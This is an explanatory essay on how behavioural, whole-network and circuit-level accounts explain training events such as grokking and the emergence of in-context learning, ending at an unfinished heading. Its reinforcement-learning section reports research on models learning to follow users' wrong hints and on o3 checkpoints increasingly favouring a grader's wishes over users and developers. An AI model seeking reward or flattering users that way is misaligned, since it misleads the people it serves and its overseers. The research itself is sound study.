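# Circuit-level and behavioural explanations of what happens during neural network training

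## Training curves, circuits and two standard examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training uses examples to set them. The network's performance improves gradually over most of a training run, but occasionally it changes abruptly. The error may drop within a short window, or a network that had seemed stuck may start to answer unseen questions correctly. A training event is a change of this kind in a training curve that needs explaining.

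A behavioural explanation of a training event uses only what an observer can record from outside the network: inputs, outputs, data, error measures and training settings. A whole-network explanation refers to a property of all the weights together, such as their overall size, or to the procedure that adjusts them. A circuit explanation refers to particular parts of the network that came to perform an identifiable computation. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same event, and much of the debate is about what each adds to the others.

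### Loss, test data and seeds

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far off the network's outputs are. The networks discussed below output probabilities, and their loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. A network that guesses evenly among ten answers gives each a probability of 0.1, so its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that is certain and right has a loss of zero. At each step, an optimiser uses a batch of examples to calculate which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A training curve plots the loss, or the share of right answers, against steps or epochs. For language models, the horizontal axis is often the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed.

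Researchers hold back some examples as test data (or validation data), which the optimiser never uses. A network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising it, so only the test curve shows whether the network generalises, meaning that what it learned carries over to new cases.

Many training set-ups also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight then stays large only if fitting the training data keeps counteracting the shrinkage.

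The seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs with different seeds differ only by chance, but those differences can matter a good deal. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a very small network of 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10 (add two digits, keep the last digit of the sum). All ten runs eventually generalised, but the jump in test accuracy came between about epochs 320 and 760, even though the runs shared the same initial weights, which came from earlier training on text. In the same project, a single run had suggested that graphics processors suppress generalisation, but the effect vanished once Ootani compared many seeds.

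A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one moment of training. Researchers need checkpoints to examine the inside of a network as it was during a training event, and they will miss anything that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints.

### Heads, layers and circuits

The networks in both examples below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

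Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones, and copies in a mixture of information from them. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. MLP layers process each position separately, transforming the information already there. At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's logit raises its probability if the other logits stay the same. Because the components add their outputs together, it makes sense to ask how much one head contributed to the logit of the right answer.

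A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it formally as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components (or the features they represent) as nodes and the flow of information as edges. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

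### Ablation and activation patching

A head may look as if it does something useful without the network relying on it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's contribution and measuring how the network performs without it. A circuit is load-bearing if removing it substantially harms the behaviour. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that set the outputs of all pattern-continuing heads to zero in three language models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The 3-billion model did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so other parts of it must have contributed to the predictions. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm. Without that control, the drop might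 only have shown that removing any heads harms performance.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, lists the component's average output, random values, and its output on another input as alternatives to zero. The choice matters because a replacement unlike the values that normally occur in the network can break the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the component's role. Using the component's output on another input disturbs the network least.

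Activation patching takes borrowing a step further. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations (the numbers a component produces on a given input) during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a teaching tool, illustrates it with two prompts and three runs. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually measure the movement by a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and repeat the test over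 many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because networks often have redundant pathways and a second copy of the information can hide the effect of replacing the first. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was elsewhere, which overlooks this possibility. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of altering the prompt can also lead to different conclusions about the same network.

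Researchers use these tools to test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it receives activations from an altered input. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

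### Grokking

The first standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 96 and arithmetic wraps round at 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of all the equations and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

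Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, which means that for most of that time the network was assigning less and less probability to the right answers to unseen equations.

The delay depends on how much data the network gets. Power and colleagues trained networks on 25 to 30 per cent of the table for a related task, combining permutations of five objects. They found that each percentage point of data they removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, while the time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, the two curves rise more or less together, so there is little delay. For some operations, the network never generalised within the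 allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Much of the later work uses the version that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. Across five seeds, the networks fitted the training pairs quickly, but test accuracy reached nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs. They also worked out the network's internal algorithm, which is based on trigonometry.

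Grokking does not require weight decay in general, but weight decay strongly affects whether and when it happens. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their set-up without regularisation, the family of constraints that includes weight decay. Yet Power and colleagues saw it in a million-step run with no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that delayed generalisation can occur without it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared architectures, depths and activation functions, and found that weight decay was the dominant control over whether and when grokking happens. In Ootani's small network, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20 to 90 per cent as weight decay increased, then collapsed to zero as it increased further.

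Something similar may happen in language models, though the match is loose. A language model is trained on most of its text only once, and there is no natural split between training and test questions. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) created a substitute for this split by sorting pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences according to whether the decisive phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical phenomena, models of 35 to 130 million weights generally reached 80 per cent accuracy on pairs whose phrase had appeared before they reached it on the rest. The researchers chose phenomena in which a delay would be measurable, so the result shows that such lags exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

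### The early window in language models

The second example comes from ordinary language-model training. Text later in a passage is easier to predict than text near its start, because there is more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the term in-context learning for this drop in loss over the course of a passage. (Others reserve it for picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.) They measure it with the in-context learning score:

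in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token, averaged over many passages.

Since a useful context lowers the loss, the score is negative, and researchers usually quote its absolute value. Olsson and colleagues tracked it in 34 transformers of up to 13 billion weights. Early in training it was below 0.15 nats. Then, in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in their small models), it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means the right token gets, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Models of very different sizes ended up at nearly the same figure, except for single-layer models, which never acquired much in-context learning.

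The token positions 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave the same pattern. The flat stretch afterwards is more likely to mislead. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling throughout training, so the model may need new abilities to keep loss at the 500th token lower by the same amount, and the score would not show them.

On the ordinary loss curve, all this amounts to a small bump, a stretch where the loss falls visibly faster than just before and just after. The loss is an average over every position in every kind of text, and most of it reflects general competence that has nothing to do with long contexts. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another removes much of that shared part. Some predictions also get worse, which partly offsets the improvements in the average. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the window on the opening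 paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The final piece of "Dursleys", a name that keeps recurring, became much easier to predict, while "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". Even a small bump suggests a widespread change, since a skill like arithmetic would barely affect the curve.

The original observations are limited because each model had one training run, and the larger ones had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. In the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was also still ramping up until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) addressed some of these gaps in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, where they dated the window by the appearance of pattern-continuing heads. They put the range across studies at 64 million to 3 billion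 tokens, and found that the timing depends on batch size and context length but not detectably on model size. Six configurations that they repeated with three seeds gave closely matching dates. They also note that the first public checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when the event is probably over.

### What a full description would leave open

The behavioural record of both events could be much more detailed. A log of the loss on every example, at every step, for a hundred seeds would show when each event happens, on which examples, and under which settings. Nanda and colleagues doubt that such curves are enough. They note that overall loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities jump, and that the loss does not explain why the jumps occur.

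A complete account of the finished network, covering the function of every head and MLP layer, would describe only the last checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head at that checkpoint shows that the network needs the head then, but not that the formation of the circuit produced the ability. The components that perform a function can also change during training, so those performing it at the end may not be the ones that first did. It is therefore unclear whether a complete description of either the training curve or the final network would explain what happened during training.

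## What a behavioural explanation can establish

### Describing a curve and explaining it

A behavioural explanation has to include a claim about how changing the metric, the data or the reward would make a training event move, shrink or disappear. An S-shaped curve fitted to the jump in test accuracy that marks grokking only describes the event. The fit yields a midpoint and a slope, and it may pass through every recorded point, but it gives no reason to expect any particular result if someone doubles the weight decay. Power and colleagues' finding that networks take longer to generalise when they have less training data is more explanatory, because it predicts how the curve would change with the amount of data.

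Good prediction does not guarantee an explanation. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and computing budget, forecast the final loss of language models well enough that companies use them to plan training runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers could predict a property by fitting data from past runs without understanding what drives it. Researchers could also try enough training configurations to find one that produces a desired property without knowing why it works. The paper therefore treats the ability to predict and redirect training as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding.

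### Jumps that come from the metric

The simplest behavioural explanation of a jump in performance is that the scoring method created it. This argument comes from a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these sudden abilities came from the researchers' choice of metric.

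Take a sum whose answer is five tokens long, scored 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Since the loss per token is L = −ln p, the score is also e^(−5L), so a steady fall in loss produces an uneven rise in the score:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Chance that all 5 are right |
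|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than five percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26. Each increase lowers the expected number of wrong tokens by half a token. The contrast is sharper for longer answers. These figures assume that each token's error is independent of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the curves they calculated under this assumption look much like the published ones.

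Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.2 gets all five tokens right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions and look completely incapable.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps for a slightly different reason, which is that they give full credit as soon as the right option becomes the most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the score as the probability that a continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. If Z is similar across questions, it crosses τ on many of them at nearly the same time.

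Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, ability appeared suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (roughly, how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer), the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula requires. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two of the 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

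The intervention changes only the scoring, not the network, so the result is hard to dispute for those particular outputs. But the GPT-3 comparison had only four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, which is too few to rule out a jump between two of them. The study also compared finished models of different sizes, whereas a training event happens within one model over time. The same algebra applies to successive checkpoints, so the metric is worth checking in both cases.

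The two standard examples, grokking and the rise in the in-context learning score, both persist under continuous metrics. In grokking, test loss is continuous and still improved only after a long delay, so a continuous metric changes the shape of the event but does not remove the delay. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and it still rose within a narrow window. Even where the choice of metric explains a jump, it does not explain why the probability of each correct token was rising.

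### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work found several sharp changes that show up in continuous measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams covering many subjects. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both began to climb once the loss on the training text fell below a certain value. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, had been improving earlier but was no better than random guessing until that point. Because the paper plots performance against loss rather than time, the result shows that ability depends sharply on how well the model predicts text, but not how quickly the model passed through the threshold.

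Mixing data can have a similar effect. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text and found two abrupt transitions in how well models learned the biographical facts, one as model size increased and one as the share of biographies increased. Both transitions appeared in validation loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that, during training, several continuous statistics of the text that small models generate, including word length and vocabulary, break at the same time. This is evidence that the breaks are not an artifact of any single measure, although the statistics are not independent because they all come from the same text.

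Chance explains some of the remaining sharpness. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and a cluster that could not, with few in between. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they tend to see the most common outcome. If 40 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the most common outcome changes from failure to success, although the success rate has risen by only 20 percentage points.

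To rule out exact-match scoring as the cause of the two clusters, they replaced it with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The clusters remained. They then took a pretrained language model with half a billion weights, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they could not follow the answer format. With 10 per cent, the runs split into two clusters, and with more than 20 per cent, all 80 performed at about chance level or better. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss. Resetting the top of one pretrained model takes less compute than 80 independent training runs, but it probably understates how much full runs would differ.

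This explanation predicts that averaging over many seeds will smooth the curve, even though individual runs still jump, and that more relevant data will raise the share of successful runs. Some thresholds remain. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. The explanation also does not identify what successful runs acquired that failed runs lacked.

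### Jumps hidden in an average

Averages can also hide when a network acquires individual capabilities. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) warns that a jump in a metric does not establish that the network has a new capability, and that average loss may be smooth when a network acquires several capabilities at once. In the quantisation model, this is why loss curves are usually so smooth.

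Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that what a network has to learn comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law: the k-th quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α), where α is a positive number. Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After the network has learned the first n, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the sum of all the later shares, which for large n is roughly

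k^−(1+α) summed over k > n ≈ n^−α / α.

The result is a smooth power law, even though each quantum arrived in a single step. If α = 1, for example, the first quantum matters for about 61 per cent of predictions. About 5.8 per cent of the removable loss is left after 10 quanta, and about 0.6 per cent after 100. The 101st quantum accounts for only 0.006 per cent, which is too little to see on the overall curve.

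Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to match these assumptions. Each input combined a label, indicating one of many subtasks, with a string of bits. The network had to determine whether a small subset of the bits, specific to that subtask, contained an odd number of ones. Loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly, the network learned the more frequent subtasks first, and the average loss followed a power law. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the data consist of separate subtasks. This assumption is less secure for ordinary text, because a smooth average loss could equally come from individual losses that each fall smoothly.

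The model predicts the effects of specific interventions. If researchers make one subtask more common in the data, the drop in loss on that subtask should come earlier. If they remove its examples, the drop should vanish while the drops for other subtasks stay roughly where they were. On this view, the early event in language models is visible because the ability gained helps with so many tokens. However, the model assumes that each quantum arrives abruptly, and this abruptness is what an explanation of a training event needs to account for.

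Finding such events in real training runs requires a way to sort the examples. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). An update moves all the weights at once, and POLCA splits that movement into components along a chosen set of directions. To a first approximation, the change in loss on example x that comes from direction b is

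(gradient of the loss on x, measured along b) × (movement of the weights along b).

Another term corrects for the curvature of the loss. Adding up these contributions over training gives each example a separate history for each direction. The researchers cluster examples with similar histories. In an arithmetic task, the clusters corresponded to recognisable skills, such as carrying a digit when adding. The researchers also found interpretable clusters in natural language. Biderman and colleagues cite the work as evidence that smooth overall loss curves hide breakthroughs in particular skills.

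An obvious follow-up to POLCA is to withhold the examples in one cluster and check whether that breakthrough disappears while the others remain. Without such a test, a cluster shows only that some examples improved together. POLCA is also only partly behavioural. It combines losses on individual examples, which are visible from outside, with directions in the weight space of the whole network, and so finds groups that the losses alone might not reveal. It does not identify which heads or layers carry out the skill.

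Splitting the data into groups can remove jumps as well as reveal them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how pooling easy and hard examples can create an apparent threshold even when each group's curve is smoother. Researchers therefore need a reason for their grouping that does not depend on the curve they hope to find.

### Simple statistics first

In the quantisation model, a network learns skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the data. Other explanations order learning by statistical complexity. Under the distributional simplicity bias, a network first uses simple statistics of its data, such as averages, and only later uses relations among many variables.

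*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) tested this on small photographs in ten classes. The researchers made artificial versions of the dataset by replacing the images in each class with random ones that kept only certain statistics of the originals. One version kept the average brightness of each pixel, and a richer one also kept how pairs of pixels vary together. Early in training, networks trained on the artificial images did as well on real test photographs as networks trained on the originals. They later fell behind, but those trained on richer versions kept up for longer.

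Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, altered images from one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. Networks early in training classified the altered images as members of the second class. This is stronger evidence than a matching learning curve because it shows that the simple statistics caused the early answers. Early in training, networks also did well on artificial data that reproduced only the simple statistics, but they later lost that ability.

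In text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, or how often each sequence of n tokens occurs. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2022) found that models first predict words according to their overall frequency, then move loosely towards the frequencies of word pairs, and eventually make more nuanced predictions. Belrose and colleagues found a similar progression and proved that n-gram frequencies play the same mathematical role for tokens as averages and correlations do for images.

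The account implies that training on text scrambled to preserve its word-pair frequencies would leave the earliest part of training almost unchanged, and that the model would stop improving once it needed longer patterns. It predicts the order of the stages better than their timing. A model could take a few steps or most of the run to move from one kind of statistic to the next, so the order alone does not explain a sudden drop in loss. Other behavioural work has dated an event more directly, as Aoyama and colleagues did for pattern-continuing heads. A model's outputs can also match word-pair frequencies without the model containing anything like a table of word pairs.

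### Selection during reinforcement learning

After training a model on text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give highly rewarded ones. The changes to explain at this stage are often changes in the model's habits. For instance, a model may start to agree with its users even though the reward depends only on whether its answers are correct.

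Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω be the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × change in s],

where Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the model's answers before the update, and ω averages to 1. The first term, selection, is positive when the update favours answers that have the trait. The second, transmission, covers cases in which the score of a given answer changes. For a trait visible in the text it is zero, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it.

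Suppose a model follows the user's hint in 40 per cent of its answers, and an update makes each of those answers 10 per cent more likely. Then ω is 1.1 for those answers and about 0.93 for the rest. The covariance is 0.04, and the model now follows the hint in 44 per cent of its answers.

This equation, known as the Price equation, follows from the definitions and holds for every update, even a random one, so it cannot explain anything by itself. Computing ω also requires the model from after the update, so the close match Soubki and colleagues found between calculated and measured changes confirms their sampling method but does not show that the equation can forecast changes. The explanation comes from the further claim that reward determines which answers gain probability, so a trait that happens to accompany high reward will spread even if the reward does not depend on it. They call this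 hitchhiking.

Two experiments tested the claim. The first used a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and varied the correlation between an irrelevant trait and answer quality while keeping the reward fixed. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The second trained a language model of half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, but the suggestion was right in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of cases. To measure how much the model followed suggestions, the experiment gave it 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions each and counted how often its answer changed with the suggestion.

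Models trained with hints that were at least 50 per cent accurate followed almost every wrong hint in the test. A hint that is right half the time is much better than a blind guess among four options, so following it earned reward for a model that was poor at arithmetic. The result comes from one small model with three seeds per condition, but it supports a causal claim about the training data because the researchers set the accuracy of the hints themselves.

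Selection can act only on answers the model could already give. The derivation assumes that an update never gives probability to an answer that had none before, and in the toy system a trait that no answer displayed could not spread. Traits measured inside the network raise a further problem, because an update can change how the network represents the trait, which can make the transmission term hard to interpret. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem when they tracked internal features by training only the layers above the one they were reading.

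Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the ones that favour unwanted traits. Selection reasoning suggests that variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure, because it may favour strategies that work across many tasks. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model that works out what its grader rewards can use the same approach everywhere, whereas a trick for one kind of task doesn't help on the others. The argument depends on how much learning carries over from one task to the next, since variety gives reward-seeking no advantage if the model has to learn it afresh for each task.

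Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement-learning run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A failed replication on one other model does not refute the selection account, which allows different training pressures to produce different outcomes. But showing that those pressures explain the difference would require measuring them in both runs.

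Selection accounts also leave the mechanism open, in some cases deliberately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a behavioural selection model in which a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces. In this model, some patterns are also more likely than others from the start. Redwood attributes "motivations" to an AI system only to predict its outputs, and does not claim that anything inside the system has the form of a motivation.

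### The same curve from different computations

A training curve records one number per checkpoint, and many different networks can produce the same numbers. A better test is sometimes enough to tell them apart. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, one-layer networks perfectly answered sums of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones, however wide the networks were. Deeper networks could learn to answer both. Measuring accuracy only on the trained lengths would not have revealed this difference.

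Clusters of runs like these may also differ internally. Biderman and colleagues cite research linking them to different mechanisms and to separate regions of the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports a stricter view from complexity science, that an accuracy curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot show whether an ability is emergent. On this view, researchers would have to identify an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to every individual weight.

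More testing will not always reveal which procedure a network has learned. Addition modulo 10 has only 100 possible questions. One network could add the two digits and subtract 10 if the total is 10 or more, while another could treat the digits as angles on a circle and add the angles. Both procedures give the right answer to all 100 questions, including any held back for testing. If the two networks also improved at the same rate, their training curves would be identical, and researchers would have to examine the weights or activations to tell which network used which procedure.

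## What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a training event

Knowing which procedure each of the two modulo-10 networks uses would explain how it gets its answers, but not why the answers became right at epoch 500 rather than epoch 50, or why one of the networks ended up with angles. Similarly, in biology, explaining how an organ works doesn't explain how it came to exist. Philosophers of science have developed distinctions between these kinds of explanation that also apply to neural networks.

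### Parts and activities

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. A complete description shows how each stage produces the next. If a mechanism runs A → B → C and nobody can specify the activity behind one of the arrows, the explanation has a gap there. The activities must also have a certain order, rate and duration.

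Both circuits and training fit this definition. A circuit's entities are attention heads and MLP layers, its activities include attending and copying, and it runs from an input text to a prediction. In training, the entities are weights, the activities are the optimiser's adjustments, and the process runs from random initial weights to a trained network. "The mechanism behind an ability" can therefore mean either the computation that produces the right outputs or the training process that built that computation.

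Later philosophers dropped the requirement of regularity so that the definition would cover mechanisms that operate only once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). The broader definition is useful for training events because researchers often have only one run of a large model. They can explain that run mechanistically, but they won't know whether the explanation holds for other runs.

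### Constitutive and etiological explanation

The most important distinction here is between etiological explanations, which give the causal history of a phenomenon, and constitutive explanations, which describe its internal workings. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew it in 1984. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the etiological explanation of a balloon's expansion is that its temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules inside now move faster and push harder on the rubber. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, an etiological explanation would describe how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives, and a constitutive one would describe how people encode such memories.

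A circuit found in a finished network gives a constitutive explanation of how the network's parts produce its behaviour. A training event is a change at a particular time, so explaining it also requires an etiological account of what caused the change. Researchers can look for the circuit at checkpoints before and after the event to see what changed inside the network, but this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

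Etiological explanations do not have to describe a mechanism. Smoking can explain a case of lung cancer even if the person giving the explanation doesn't know how smoke damages cells. Similarly, a small training set can explain why a network generalised late. Philosophers call a model purely phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modifying factors but not its internal structure. Such a model has no value as a constitutive explanation, but it may contain good etiological information. Many behavioural explanations can likewise identify real causes of a training event without describing the steps in between.

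### Whether a part belongs to the mechanism

Any network contains many components that have nothing to do with a given behaviour. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for sorting the relevant parts from the rest, called mutual manipulability. As Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it, three conditions are together sufficient to show that a component X is relevant to a system's behaviour:

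1. X is part of the system.
2. Some change to what X does changes the behaviour.
3. Some change to the behaviour changes what X does.

Pattern-continuing heads can meet all three criteria. They are part of the network, zeroing them makes its predictions on repeated sequences worse, and giving the network a repeated sequence changes where the heads attend.

Critics objected that the test treats a part and its whole as if they were cause and effect. The electrical spike in a nerve cell does not cause its own rising phase, because the rising phase is part of the spike. A clean experiment on cause and effect would also require changing a whole behaviour while leaving all its parts alone, which is impossible. Craver and colleagues responded by describing a behaviour as a process that leads from an input to an output. A relevant component is one that lies causally between the two. Experimenters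 can establish this by changing the input and observing the component, and by changing the component and observing the output.

Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revision preserves the original idea without its confusions. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, accepts that the revision removes the incoherence but argues that it does so by reducing the part-whole relation to a causal one. Little of this dispute matters for studying neural networks, because the computational graph already shows which components lie between input and output, and activation patching can measure how much passes through them.

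The objection does affect how to word claims about training. It is safer to use "the jump" to mean the rise in test accuracy, which the strengthening of the circuit can cause because accuracy depends on the network's outputs. If "the jump" means the network's switch to a new way of computing its answers, the strengthening is part of the jump and cannot also be its cause. Like ablation, mutual manipulability applies to one checkpoint at a time, so a head that passes the test at the end of training may have formed long after the event.

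### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (2000) offers a criterion that covers both circuit-level and behavioural explanations. A relationship is explanatory if it correctly describes how one thing would change if another did, so that people could in principle use it for manipulation and control, even if nobody can do so in practice. Woodward later described this as answering "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, since forcing the needle down would not bring rain.

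A behavioural explanation can meet Woodward's criterion, so it doesn't automatically favour circuits. A circuit explanation has to answer additional questions, such as what would have happened if a particular attention head had formed 1,000 steps earlier or had never formed.

It also has to be clear which feature of the event is at issue. A correct answer about the delay may be no help with the speed. Five questions separate the main features:

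- **What changed inside?** Which components or connections differ before and after the event?
- **Why did it change at all?** Why did the network not stay as it was?
- **Why then?** Why did the event not come much earlier or later?
- **Why so fast?** Why was the change not spread over the whole run?
- **Why this solution and not another?** Why did the network arrive at this computation when others would have fitted the training data?

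The question of what changed inside calls for a constitutive comparison. The other four call for causal history.

### The five questions applied to an invented curve

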